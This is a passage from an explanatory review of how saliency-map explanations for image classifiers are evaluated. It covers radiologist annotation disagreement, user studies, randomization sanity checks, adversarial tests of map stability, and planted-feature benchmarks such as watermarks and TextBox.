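Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each reader gave each answer just as often, but to randomly chosen cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

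VinDr-CXR is a public set of 18,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, with boxes drawn by 17 radiologists. According to *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists independently marked each of the 15,000 training images, and five reached a consensus on each of the 3,000 test images. A training image can therefore have several overlapping boxes for one lesion, or a box that only one of the three radiologists drew.

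Anyone who uses the training images as a reference needs a rule for such cases. Vutukuri and colleagues merged boxes whose IoU was at least 0.3. That rule would merge the regions of annotators A and B into one lesion. But if two radiologists mark the same lesion with boxes of equal size, and the overlap covers 40% of each box, the IoU is 0.25 and the dataset appears to contain two lesions.

Radiologists can agree on where an abnormality is but disagree on what to call it. Vutukuri and colleagues cite disagreement rates of up to 20% on X-rays with findings and say that much of this disagreement is about how to classify an abnormality, for example as consolidation or infiltration. This matters for a localization test because a saliency map explains one class at a time. If a classifier outputs "consolidation" for an abnormality that the radiologist labelled "infiltration", the test has no reference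 region for consolidation.

*An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022) reports agreement between radiologists, measured directly in a clinical test of an AI reading system that is also called VinDr-CXR. The radiologists agreed with each other on 90.2% to 90.7% of readings, with kappas from 0.519 to 0.556, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 80% of the readings. These figures measure agreement about what the X-ray shows, but two readers who agree that a lesion is present may still draw different boxes around it.

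Annotators also miss abnormalities. Vutukuri and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists overlooked about a third of the significant abnormalities in patients with confirmed disease. If the annotator missed a lesion and the classifier found it, a saliency map that faithfully highlights the lesion is scored as an error. A consensus of five annotators reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because some lesions are hard for everyone to see.

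### A check of the MS-CXR boxes

MS-CXR is a public dataset in which radiologists' boxes mark the visual evidence for eight findings on chest X-rays. For *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two other radiologists checked 120 of these boxes, 15 for each finding. Each radiologist saw the X-ray with the box in red and the finding's name. They rated a box "accurate" if it covered the finding's primary location, and "partial" if it missed important regions or included much unrelated anatomy. They could also choose "inaccurate" or "cannot tell".

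One radiologist rated 58 of the 120 boxes accurate and the other rated 47 accurate, with 40 boxes in common. Both rated 55 other boxes (46% of the sample) not accurate, although another radiologist had drawn them as the right answer. The two raters therefore agreed on 95 boxes, or 79%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Kappa is 0.58 for "accurate or not" and 0.533 on the full four-level scale.

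Whether the radiologists accepted a box depended heavily on the finding. Both accepted every box for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but each accepted at most one of the 15 boxes for edema, which is fluid in the lungs. The heart has a visible border, while edema often spreads through both lungs and no single rectangle fits it well. The quality of the boxes may therefore partly explain why localization scores in chest X-ray benchmarks differ between findings, and why Luo and colleagues reported a high pointing-game score for enlarged hearts.

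The check somewhat underrated the MS-CXR boxes because the radiologists judged each one alone. Some findings have several boxes on the same X-ray, so when one box covers only the left half of a finding, another may cover the right half. An evaluator could reduce this problem by merging all the boxes for a finding before scoring a map. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest this for their own experiments, and also suggest using reference regions drawn by several radiologists.

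Agreement can also improve with practice. The radiologists in REFLACX showed relatively low agreement on labels, in line with other studies of chest X-rays. Between the first two phases, the team discussed X-rays on which the radiologists' ellipses overlapped little. Such discussion makes a reference more consistent, but some of that consistency comes from adopting a convention about where to draw boundaries.

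### The region as a hypothesis about the classifier

Even if all these problems were solved and a large panel of experts agreed on every pixel, their region might not be the right answer for a saliency map, because the experts see the image and the label but not the classifier. Their region records where the finding is, or what a person would use to recognize it. The classifier may rely on other features, since training favored any that predicted the label, including shortcuts such as the chest drain.

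An evaluator who treats the experts' region as the correct map has to assume that the classifier relies on what people rely on, which is often what the evaluator wants to find out. If the assumption is false, a faithful map can score badly, as in the example of the car and the road. More annotators and finer outlines don't solve this problem, because they only show more precisely what people would mark. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark does not measure fidelity to the classifier and assumes that the explanations are already faithful.

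The annotated region may not capture what people rely on. Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists read 100 X-rays on which a finding was present, once unaltered and once with the MS-CXR box blacked out. With the box blacked out, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13.3%. On the X-rays whose boxes the first radiologist had rated accurate, the figures rose to 62.2% and 24.4%. So box quality matters, but even with boxes rated accurate, the second radiologist usually gave the same answer without seeing the marked region.

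These numbers probably understate how much the radiologists used the marked region on the original X-rays. Their instructions were to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle covered the part they needed, so they may have turned to secondary signs they would otherwise have ignored. The rectangles also appeared only on X-rays with a finding, which an alert reader might have noticed. Still, the region that marks a finding is clearly not the same as the region an expert needs to recognize it.

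A defender of human references can reply that some evaluations aren't about reliance. For example, a hospital may want to know whether to show heatmaps to its radiologists at all. If a map for "pneumonia" highlights the collarbone, it will distract the radiologist, whatever the classifier relied on. The hospital is evaluating clinical acceptability, and expert consensus is the natural standard for that, as it is for a written report. On this view, disagreement among radiologists is a reason to consult more of them.

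The reply is correct that human judgment is the right measure of acceptability, since acceptability is a form of plausibility. But the hospital also needs to know whether its classifier uses the lesion, because an acceptable map can make a wrong prediction more convincing. Mohseni and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which unfaithful explanations led people to accept wrong predictions and misleading ones raised their trust.

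### Whether people work better with well-placed maps

Even the claim that localization scores measure how acceptable a map is to people needs evidence that people prefer or benefit from maps with high scores. Two user studies from 2021 looked for such evidence. In the study by Mohseni and colleagues, 200 online workers rated the cat and dog maps from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated at 0.27 with the scores against object masks, which cover the whole animal, and at 0.43 with the scores against the workers' masks, which cover its telling parts. Neither score predicted the ratings well.

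The ratings were also biased. Nobody gave any map fewer than 3 points, although several maps scored below 0.3 on both references. Most of these maps marked only one animal in a picture of several. The workers rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference that the measured scores did not justify. They also penalized maps less for marking the background than for missing parts of the animal. Many shortcuts are in the background, so someone reviewing maps for shortcuts may pass one that marks both the animal and its cage.

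Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured people's performance on a task instead of their opinions. The 320 lay participants saw photographs, each with a label and confidence score from the CNN ResNet-34, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. The researchers then tested whether participants did better on images whose maps had better localization scores.

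Localization scores hardly correlated with accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the box test with a threshold of 0.5. For Grad-CAM on pictures of dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images, all correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest of these correlations, the localization score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

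These correlations support a narrower conclusion than the paper suggests. Nguyen and colleagues computed them only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the human boxes mark the true class. The right response was therefore always to accept the label. Well-placed maps did little to help people accept correct labels, but they might still help people catch wrong ones.

Another comparison in the study is stronger evidence against localization as a measure of explanation. One group of participants saw maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. Across all the ImageNet images, including some altered to fool the network, this group was right 72.1% of the time. The Grad-CAM group scored 72.6%, the Extremal Perturbation group 73.9%, and a group with no map 72.4%. The differences among the three kinds of map were not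 statistically significant. A group that saw three similar training images instead of a map did better, at 76.1%. Heatmaps did help on unaltered ImageNet photographs weighted to their natural mix, where accuracy was as high as 88.8%, against 84.8% with confidence scores alone, but the maps made without the classifier also helped on those photographs.

### Human and machine evidence since 2021

Both studies used older CNNs and mostly lay participants, so their numbers may not carry over to current models or to radiologists. Later research has tested the assumption behind human references more directly, by comparing people's importance maps with those of many classifiers. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) computed the rank correlation between each classifier's saliency maps and the ClickMe maps. They divided it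 by the agreement among people, which they measured by randomly splitting the players into two halves and correlating the halves' maps. This agreement averaged 0.66 over 1,000 splits, so a classifier with a raw correlation of 0.33 scores 0.5.

Fel and colleagues found that standard networks aligned less with people as their ImageNet accuracy rose. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that the trade-off remains when the maps are 16 times coarser, so fine detail that people don't click on does not fully explain it. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) describes a growing gap as networks pass human accuracy. The best match in that comparison was a ResNet50 trained on images altered to fool it, whose maps explained about half of the variance in the human ones.

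If this trend is real, human references become a worse guide to what classifiers rely on as classifiers improve. But the 2025 paper uses smoothed gradients to represent what the networks rely on, so a low correlation could arise because the map is inaccurate or because the classifier relies on different parts of the image than people do.

Fel and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding a term to the training objective that penalizes a network when its importance maps differ from the ClickMe maps. The resulting networks had the best alignment of all. This training may well have changed what the networks use. But once a network has been trained to produce maps that match human ones, a high score on the same kind of reference is no longer independent evidence that the network relies on the regions those maps highlight.

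Researchers continue to use ClickMe as a standard. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), a study of models that combine classification with image generation, follows the protocol of Fel and colleagues and calls the ClickMe maps a direct measure of the evidence people rely on. This claim is too strong because players mark what they believe will help a student, and the game doesn't test whether they rely on those parts of the image themselves. The study's classifiers also use features from a separate pretrained network, and the researchers designed their saliency maps so that this network's gradients would not dominate. The alignment scores therefore depend on that design as well as on the players' clicks.

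## Why one score cannot separate a bad map from a bad classifier

A saliency map should score well on localization if the classifier relies on the object, the map shows this faithfully, and the annotator drew the region in the right place. A low score suggests that at least one of these conditions has failed, but not which one. A high score is ambiguous too, because an unfaithful map can highlight the object even when the classifier relies on something else.

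### Four combinations of map and classifier

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a classifier that labels photographs "baseball bat". It may rely on the bat, or it may have learned to rely on the hitter and the glove instead. If the annotator has outlined the bat correctly, there are four cases:

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
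| Classifier relies on the bat | Marks the bat: hit | Marks something else: usually a miss |
| Classifier relies on the hitter and the glove | Marks the hitter and the glove: miss | May mark the bat: hit |

A developer looking for shortcuts needs the map that marks the hitter and the glove. The evaluator counts that map as a failure, but counts an unfaithful map that marks the bat as a success, even though it hides the shortcut. Kim and colleagues conclude that localization tests confound the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a similar problem with a method that hides parts of the image. Hiding an object other than the annotated one sometimes changes the output the most.

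A classifier may also rely on the bat in some photographs and not in others. For example, it could use the glove whenever a hitter is present and the bat otherwise. Let $r$ be the share of images on which the classifier relies on the object, $f$ the probability that a map is faithful, and $b$ the probability that an unfaithful map hits the object anyway. If $f$ and $b$ are the same whatever the classifier relies on, the expected hit rate is

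$$h = f\,r + (1-f)\,b$$

A hit rate of 80% could come from perfectly faithful maps ($f=1$) of a classifier that relies on the object in 80% of images. It could also come from a classifier that never relies on the object, if its maps are never faithful ($f=0$) but still hit the object 80% of the time. With those unfaithful maps, the score would stay at 80% even if the developer retrained the classifier to rely on the object in every image.

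The same ambiguity affects comparisons between saliency methods. If the classifier relies on the object in 60% of images, a perfectly faithful method scores 60%, while a method that ignores the classifier and highlights the most prominent object could score 90%.

### An example from brain scans

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a CNN to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI scans. For pituitary tumours, its accuracy was 94.9%, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of images. Either the maps were poor or the network recognized these tumours by something other than the tumour itself. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work had predicted tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour.

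When the researchers removed pixels in the order the maps ranked them, the probability averaged 0.07 for pituitary tumours during the removal, compared with 0.39 and 0.69 for the other two types. This suggests that the pituitary maps marked something the network used. But the pituitary probability recovered slowly when the researchers restored pixels in the same order, so it may fall after almost any alteration.

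Akter and colleagues also trained a version of the network with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the image when it is cropped or flipped. Pointing-game hits rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of three measures based on altering the image, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The extra objective changed the network as well as its maps, so the localization gain does not show whether the network relies more on tumours or its maps just mark them more often.

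### How a map can look right without a trained classifier

Unfaithful maps that hit the object matter mainly if they are common, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons to think they might be. The paper compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detected edges.

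This is partly because several methods, including Integrated Gradients, multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero. With a black baseline, the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, so the map takes the shape of the digit even if the gradients are random.

The structure of a CNN can also make edges appear in a saliency map before the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units near that pixel are active. This pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. Such a map can score well on localization if the object has the strongest edges in the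 picture.

### The weight-randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this problem. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change if someone destroys them. The main version of the test has four steps:

1. Take a trained network and make a saliency map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new map for the same image.
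3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The researchers also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. They compared the maps using measures that included rank correlation between pixel values and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. A method fails if its maps stay similar after randomizing the network's weights.

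Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps can still score higher on localization than those of other methods, as they did in the Weighting Game on ResNet50.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps of a bird still showed the outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the pixel values changed almost immediately, so the rank correlation fell to zero, although it stayed high when calculated on absolute values. People who look at a heatmap without signs would probably miss the change.

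In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, then trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could only guess on new images, but its Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation.

### Criticism of the test and its use today

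Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test should not rank saliency methods. One of their objections concerns SSIM, which for two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, a covariance of 0.04 gives a factor of 0.80, while a covariance of zero gives 0.009. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent result. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

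Their other objection is that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should show it as dark before and after randomization. In one experiment with VGG-16, a lake surface stayed irrelevant after randomization while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. This objection no longer applies once the randomization reaches the lowest layers, but the objection about noise still does.

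Binder and colleagues also found that the randomization test conflicts with a direct measure of faithfulness. They blurred patches of the image and checked whether blurring a map's highest-ranked patches changed the output most. Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of what one would expect from the randomization test.

The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contain more than one object, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failure shows that a method produces explanation-like maps on a particular task, not that it ignores the weights in general.

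Researchers now mostly treat the weight-randomization test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic because of objections from Binder and colleagues. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shows that a method can do well on this test and poorly on a related one. Randomizing the weights changed the maps moderately to strongly, but shuffling the input pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024), a study of musculoskeletal X-rays by Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, five methods passed a sensitivity test but none met all four of the study's criteria for trustworthiness.

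The randomization test is most useful for interpreting a localization score. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026), a study of crop disease classifiers, provides an example. Its Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad maps put 70% to 78% of their saliency on the leaf, against a chance level of 60%. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and the randomization test showed that its maps depended substantially on image structure. SmoothGrad may therefore have scored above chance partly because the leaf is easy to see on a plain background.

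### When the prediction changes and the map does not

Randomizing the weights destroys the classifier, but another approach keeps the classifier and checks whether its maps change along with its predictions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) did this with chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They used a search procedure to find very slight pixel changes that would most affect a network.

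For each X-ray $i$, they measured how far the alteration moved the prediction, from $p_i$ to $p_i'$, and how far it moved the map, from $m_i$ to $m_i'$. Their prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) is the correlation between these two distances over the X-rays:

$$\mathrm{PSC} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D(p_i, p_i'),\; D(m_i, m_i')\big)$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A PSC of 1 means that maps and predictions change in step, and the researchers count values above 0.5 as high.

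They tested seven saliency methods on two CNNs they had trained to detect five X-ray findings. In one experiment, they searched for a way to reverse the prediction while keeping the map the same. In the other, they searched for a way to keep the prediction while moving the map towards a square in the top right corner. The table gives the range of results across methods and networks. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it.

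| Aim of the alteration | AUC before | AUC after | SSIM with the original map | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the prediction, keep the map | 0.88 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Keep the prediction, move the map | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

In one example from the first experiment, the predicted probability of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) dropped from 67.1% to 2% while the maps stayed similar. Both versions of that X-ray would probably have received about the same localization score.

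Zhang, Chao and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype. They had no access to its internals, so they gave it altered X-rays made with three networks of their own. Its average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while its own saliency maps had an SSIM above 0.88 with its original maps. An SSIM of 0.88 still allows for small changes, although the abstract describes the map as unaffected. The AUC also fell far less than it did for the in-house networks, which makes the similar maps less surprising.

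Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays. One correctly picked the altered image in 23.3% of pairs and the other in 44.8%, while guessing would give about 50%. The researchers conclude that the alterations are hard to spot, but 23.3% is so far below chance that the first radiologist may often have seen a difference and mistaken the altered image for the original.

These experiments show that a map and a prediction don't always change together, but not how often this happens on ordinary X-rays, because the search was designed to find such cases. A map that stays the same when the prediction changes also isn't always wrong. If the search changes a few pixels in the lower lung and the network switches from "atelectasis" to "no atelectasis", the network may have relied on the lower lung both times. A map that shows only where the evidence lies should then stay the same.

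### What high scores from many methods do support

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, offer a limited defence of the pointing game. They accept that a miss may be the most informative result, but argue that high scores from existing methods indicate that the classifier relies to a significant degree on the objects.

Their figures give the argument some support. On 1,000 photographs from VOC07, Grad-CAM hit the object in 90.5% of cases, while a rule that always points at the centre did so in 70.9%. On COCO, the scores were 57.1% and 26.0%. Two masking methods, RISE and Extremal Perturbation, had similar results in earlier tests on the full datasets. If the classifier did not use the objects, it would be a strange coincidence for such different methods to point to them so often.

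The hit rate $h$ is a weighted average of $r$, the share of images in which the classifier relies on the object, and $b$, the rate at which unfaithful maps hit the object. If $h$ is greater than $b$, then $r$ must be at least as large as $h$. If the centre rule's hit rate is the estimate of $b$ on VOC07, the classifier would have to rely on the object in at least 90.5% of images.

The conclusion depends on $b$ being lower than the observed score. The centre rule is a weak stand-in for an unfaithful map, because a map that follows strong edges will probably hit more objects than one that always points at the middle. If an edge-following map hit 95% of the objects, a score of 90.5% would be compatible with a classifier that relies on them almost not at all. Running the same saliency method on a fully randomized network would give a better estimate of $b$ than the centre rule.

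The formula also assumes that maps are equally likely to be faithful whatever the classifier uses. A coarse map might show a large object correctly but miss a small shortcut in a corner. If the maps were always right about objects and never right about shortcuts, the classifier would need to rely on the object in only 67% of images to produce the 90.5%.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a bias towards prominent objects, or if their developers tuned them on the same test. Sagemüller and Verdier note that several authors seem to have used the pointing game to choose their methods' settings. Zhang, Chao and colleagues warn that several methods can give consistent maps for an X-ray even when none of them is faithful.

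High accuracy does not rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut present in both the training and test images raises accuracy on both. If the shortcut lies inside the annotated region, a perfectly faithful map of it also counts as a hit.

The defence is therefore strongest for varied photographs with small, off-centre objects, and for methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. It is weaker for medical images, where anatomy fixes the position of many findings and shortcuts are well documented. Even where it holds, it supports a claim about the classifier's average behaviour, not its behaviour on any single image.

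Sagemüller and Verdier's own method scored 84.3% on VOC07, below Grad-CAM's 90.5%. They could not say whether the lower score reflected a defect in the method or greater sensitivity to erratic behaviour in the classifier. To tell which, an evaluator has to know what the classifier relies on before looking at the map, for example by planting a feature in the images that determines the label.

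## References fixed by how the image was made

An experimenter who puts the evidence into an image knows where it is without asking an annotator. But the classifier must also use that evidence, and some designs ensure this much better than others.

### Planted features, pasted objects and logical rules

In the most direct design, experimenters add a feature that determines the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Yilun Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) alter ordinary photographs, for example by adding a watermark, and reassign the labels to match. Suppose a random half of the photographs get the label 1, and only those carry the watermark. Nothing else predicts the label, so a classifier that is right on 95% of new images must depend on the watermark. The experimenter knows which pixels the watermark covers but must assume that the classifier uses all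 of it. If the classifier needs only one letter of the watermark, a saliency map that highlights only that letter is faithful but covers little of the reference region.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, paste objects from one set of photographs into scenes from another. They train one network to name the object and a second to name the scene, using the same images. The object's pixels should matter more to the object network than to the scene network, so a good saliency method should give them more weight in the object network's maps. The pasting fixes the reference region, and the networks' accuracy on mixed combinations of objects and scenes shows that they learned different tasks. It remains unknown how much weight the object should get in either map, or which part of the object the network uses.

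CLEVR-XAI, from Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids, each with a question such as "What colour is the small cube?". The rendering program records every object's pixels, and the question determines which object is needed for the answer. A network that answers many varied questions correctly has to use the right objects most of the time. The reference is less certain for questions that compare several objects, because a network might use all the objects or only some.

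Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, use short strings of symbols instead of images. In their ANDOR datasets, AND, OR and XOR rules determine the label, and some inputs never affect it. The main results come from the networks that reached 100% accuracy, about 75% of the total. Such a network's output has to depend on the inputs that the rule requires, so a required input should never get a lower saliency score than an irrelevant one.

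Every saliency method in the pair's earlier experiments failed this requirement in at least some cases. The 2025 paper extends the tests to 14 methods and 21 datasets. Many methods did worse when several inputs were needed together than when any one of several was enough.

ANDOR also shows that a single reference region can be too strict. If both inputs to an AND rule are false, either one is enough to make the output false, so there are two correct minimal explanations. The same could happen in a photograph of two dogs, where either dog is enough for the label "dog". However, ANDOR's symbol strings have no edges, textures or objects, so it cannot show how well a method localizes evidence in a picture.

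### Mosaics of several photographs

Mosaics let an evaluator test an existing classifier without training it on special images. For the Focus score, Arias-Duart and colleagues arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two of the target class and two of other classes. The score is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two target photographs, so an uninformative map scores about 0.5. The layout and the photographs' labels fix the reference. Using this reference means assuming that the classifier's evidence for "tabby cat" is mostly in the pictures of tabby cats, although nothing forces the classifier to use those pictures.

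Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested cases where this assumption should hold and where it should fail. Focus scores were much higher for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars than for mosaics of Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs. The two breeds look so similar that a picture of one probably contains evidence for the other. A low score can therefore come from a poor map or a classifier that confuses the breeds. Fresz and colleagues recommend always reading the score together with the classifier's accuracy.

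The grid pointing game uses similar mosaics, but each class appears at most once. In one version, which Fresz and colleagues attribute to Rao and colleagues, each photograph has its own output branch that receives no information from the other photographs. The class score then cannot depend on those photographs, so any saliency on them is an error. Getting this guarantee requires changing the network.

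Mosaic scores cannot show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut inside one of the photographs. If every tabby in the training data lies on the same carpet, a map that highlights only the carpet still gets the full score because the carpet is in the right photograph. A map that puts all its saliency on one pixel of that photograph also gets the full score.

### Kim and colleagues' simulated reasoning

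In the most detailed planted-feature experiment, Kim and colleagues varied both the evidence and how the classifier combines it. Their TextBox images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter stands for the baseball bat in their earlier example, and the boxes stand for the hitter and the glove. There are 12 combinations of objects, because the letter can be A, B or absent and each box can be present or absent. The researchers labelled them by seven rules:

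| Type | Rule for the label | When is the letter alone the right reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | Never |
| Simple | 1 for B, 0 for A | Always |
| Complex | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | Never |
| Complex | With the small box: 1 if the large box is also present, otherwise 0. Without it: 1 for B, 0 for A | When the small box is absent |
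| Complex | With the large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0. Without it: 1 for B, 0 for A | When the large box is absent |
| Complex | With the small box: 1 for B, 0 for A. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | Never |
| Complex | With the large box: 1 for B, 0 for A. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | Never |

In an ordinary pointing game, an annotator who thought the task was to recognize the letter would outline it in every image. Only one of the seven rules would make that outline the right reference every time. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a faithfulness test, which can reveal that a classifier has learned an effective but counterintuitive cue.

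Kim and colleagues trained a small CNN for each rule and checked its accuracy on new images of every combination. Accuracy was 100% for every combination under the simple rules and at least 90% under the complex ones. Some combinations differ by only one object, so correct answers on both show whether that object changes the output, which connects the reference to the classifier.

The researchers tested ten leading saliency methods, or 15 counting variants. They computed the energy-based score separately for relevant and irrelevant objects. A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of its saliency was on the relevant objects. They also computed IoU after keeping only as many of the brightest pixels as the relevant object contains.

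The paper uses an example to explain its preference for the energy-based score. Suppose a map gives the relevant object a value of 1, an irrelevant object 0.8 and the background 0.001. The energy-based scores are 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one. The brightest pixels are all on the relevant object, so the IoUs are 1 and 0 and don't reflect the saliency on the irrelevant object.

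Under the simple rules, most methods put on average more than half of their saliency on the relevant object. Kim and colleagues say this agrees with earlier pointing-game results, but they did not run an ordinary pointing game on the same images, so the results can't be compared numerically. The methods did worse when more objects were visible, even though the extra objects had no effect on the label.

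Scores fell for every method under the complex rules. The strongest methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), barely reached an average energy-based score of 0.5, and every method averaged below 0.5 on IoU. Only one method succeeded on all the combinations that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and it did so under only one rule.

Under the fifth rule in the table, 13 of the 15 variants got their lowest score on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. These images get the label 0, and the reference is the large box, because the letter has no effect here. Most variants put more saliency on the letter than on the box. Marking the letter is an error, but the reference is also incomplete, because the small box's absence is part of the reason for the label and no region can mark it.

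The 0.5 threshold is also much harder to reach for small objects. If a map makes each pixel in the large box 100 times as bright as each pixel outside it, the box gets 71% of the saliency. The same contrast gives the small box only 28%, so the map fails. Kim and colleagues also compared the average saliency per pixel, which removes much of this size effect. Under the complex rules, some methods still gave irrelevant objects clearly more saliency per pixel than relevant ones.

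Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the closely related deconvolution method failed on all the mixed combinations, even under the simple rules. The black background may explain much of this, because it gives Integrated Gradients and several other successful methods an advantage that these four lack. With a black baseline, those successful methods automatically give a black background zero saliency, so all the saliency falls on the white objects.

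The networks also differed between the simple and complex rules, because the smaller network could not learn the complex rules well enough. The larger one has one more layer that halves the resolution of the feature maps. This could partly explain Grad-CAM's particularly large drop if, as usual, its maps came from the last convolutional layer. But the general drop also appeared with AlexNet and VGG-16, so a change of network cannot fully explain it.

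### A watermark that matters to one network and not to another

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can distinguish a feature that a network has learned to use from one that merely stands out. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each. The third set had no watermarks.

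The researchers trained 25 CNNs on each type of set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They then tested every network on all three types of image. The table shows the average AUC as a percentage:

| Training set | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
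| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUC fell by 13 points when it no longer predicted the label. The balanced networks did about equally well whether or not the watermark was correlated with dogs, so they had not learned to treat it as a sign of a dog.

Clark and colleagues made saliency maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages over several baselines), deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They divided the average saliency in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three types of network, this ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for the same images with it.

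For the confounded and balanced networks together, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as evidence explained only 2% to 3%. The difference was in the expected direction but far too small to help someone looking at a heatmap. An edge detector also marked the watermark.

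This weakens a well-known argument for LRP. An earlier study found that the method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was more common in that class. The classifier may have used it. But Clark and colleagues ran LRP with the same settings and got similar maps from networks for which the watermark carried no information about the label, so the highlight alone is weak evidence that a classifier relies on the watermark.

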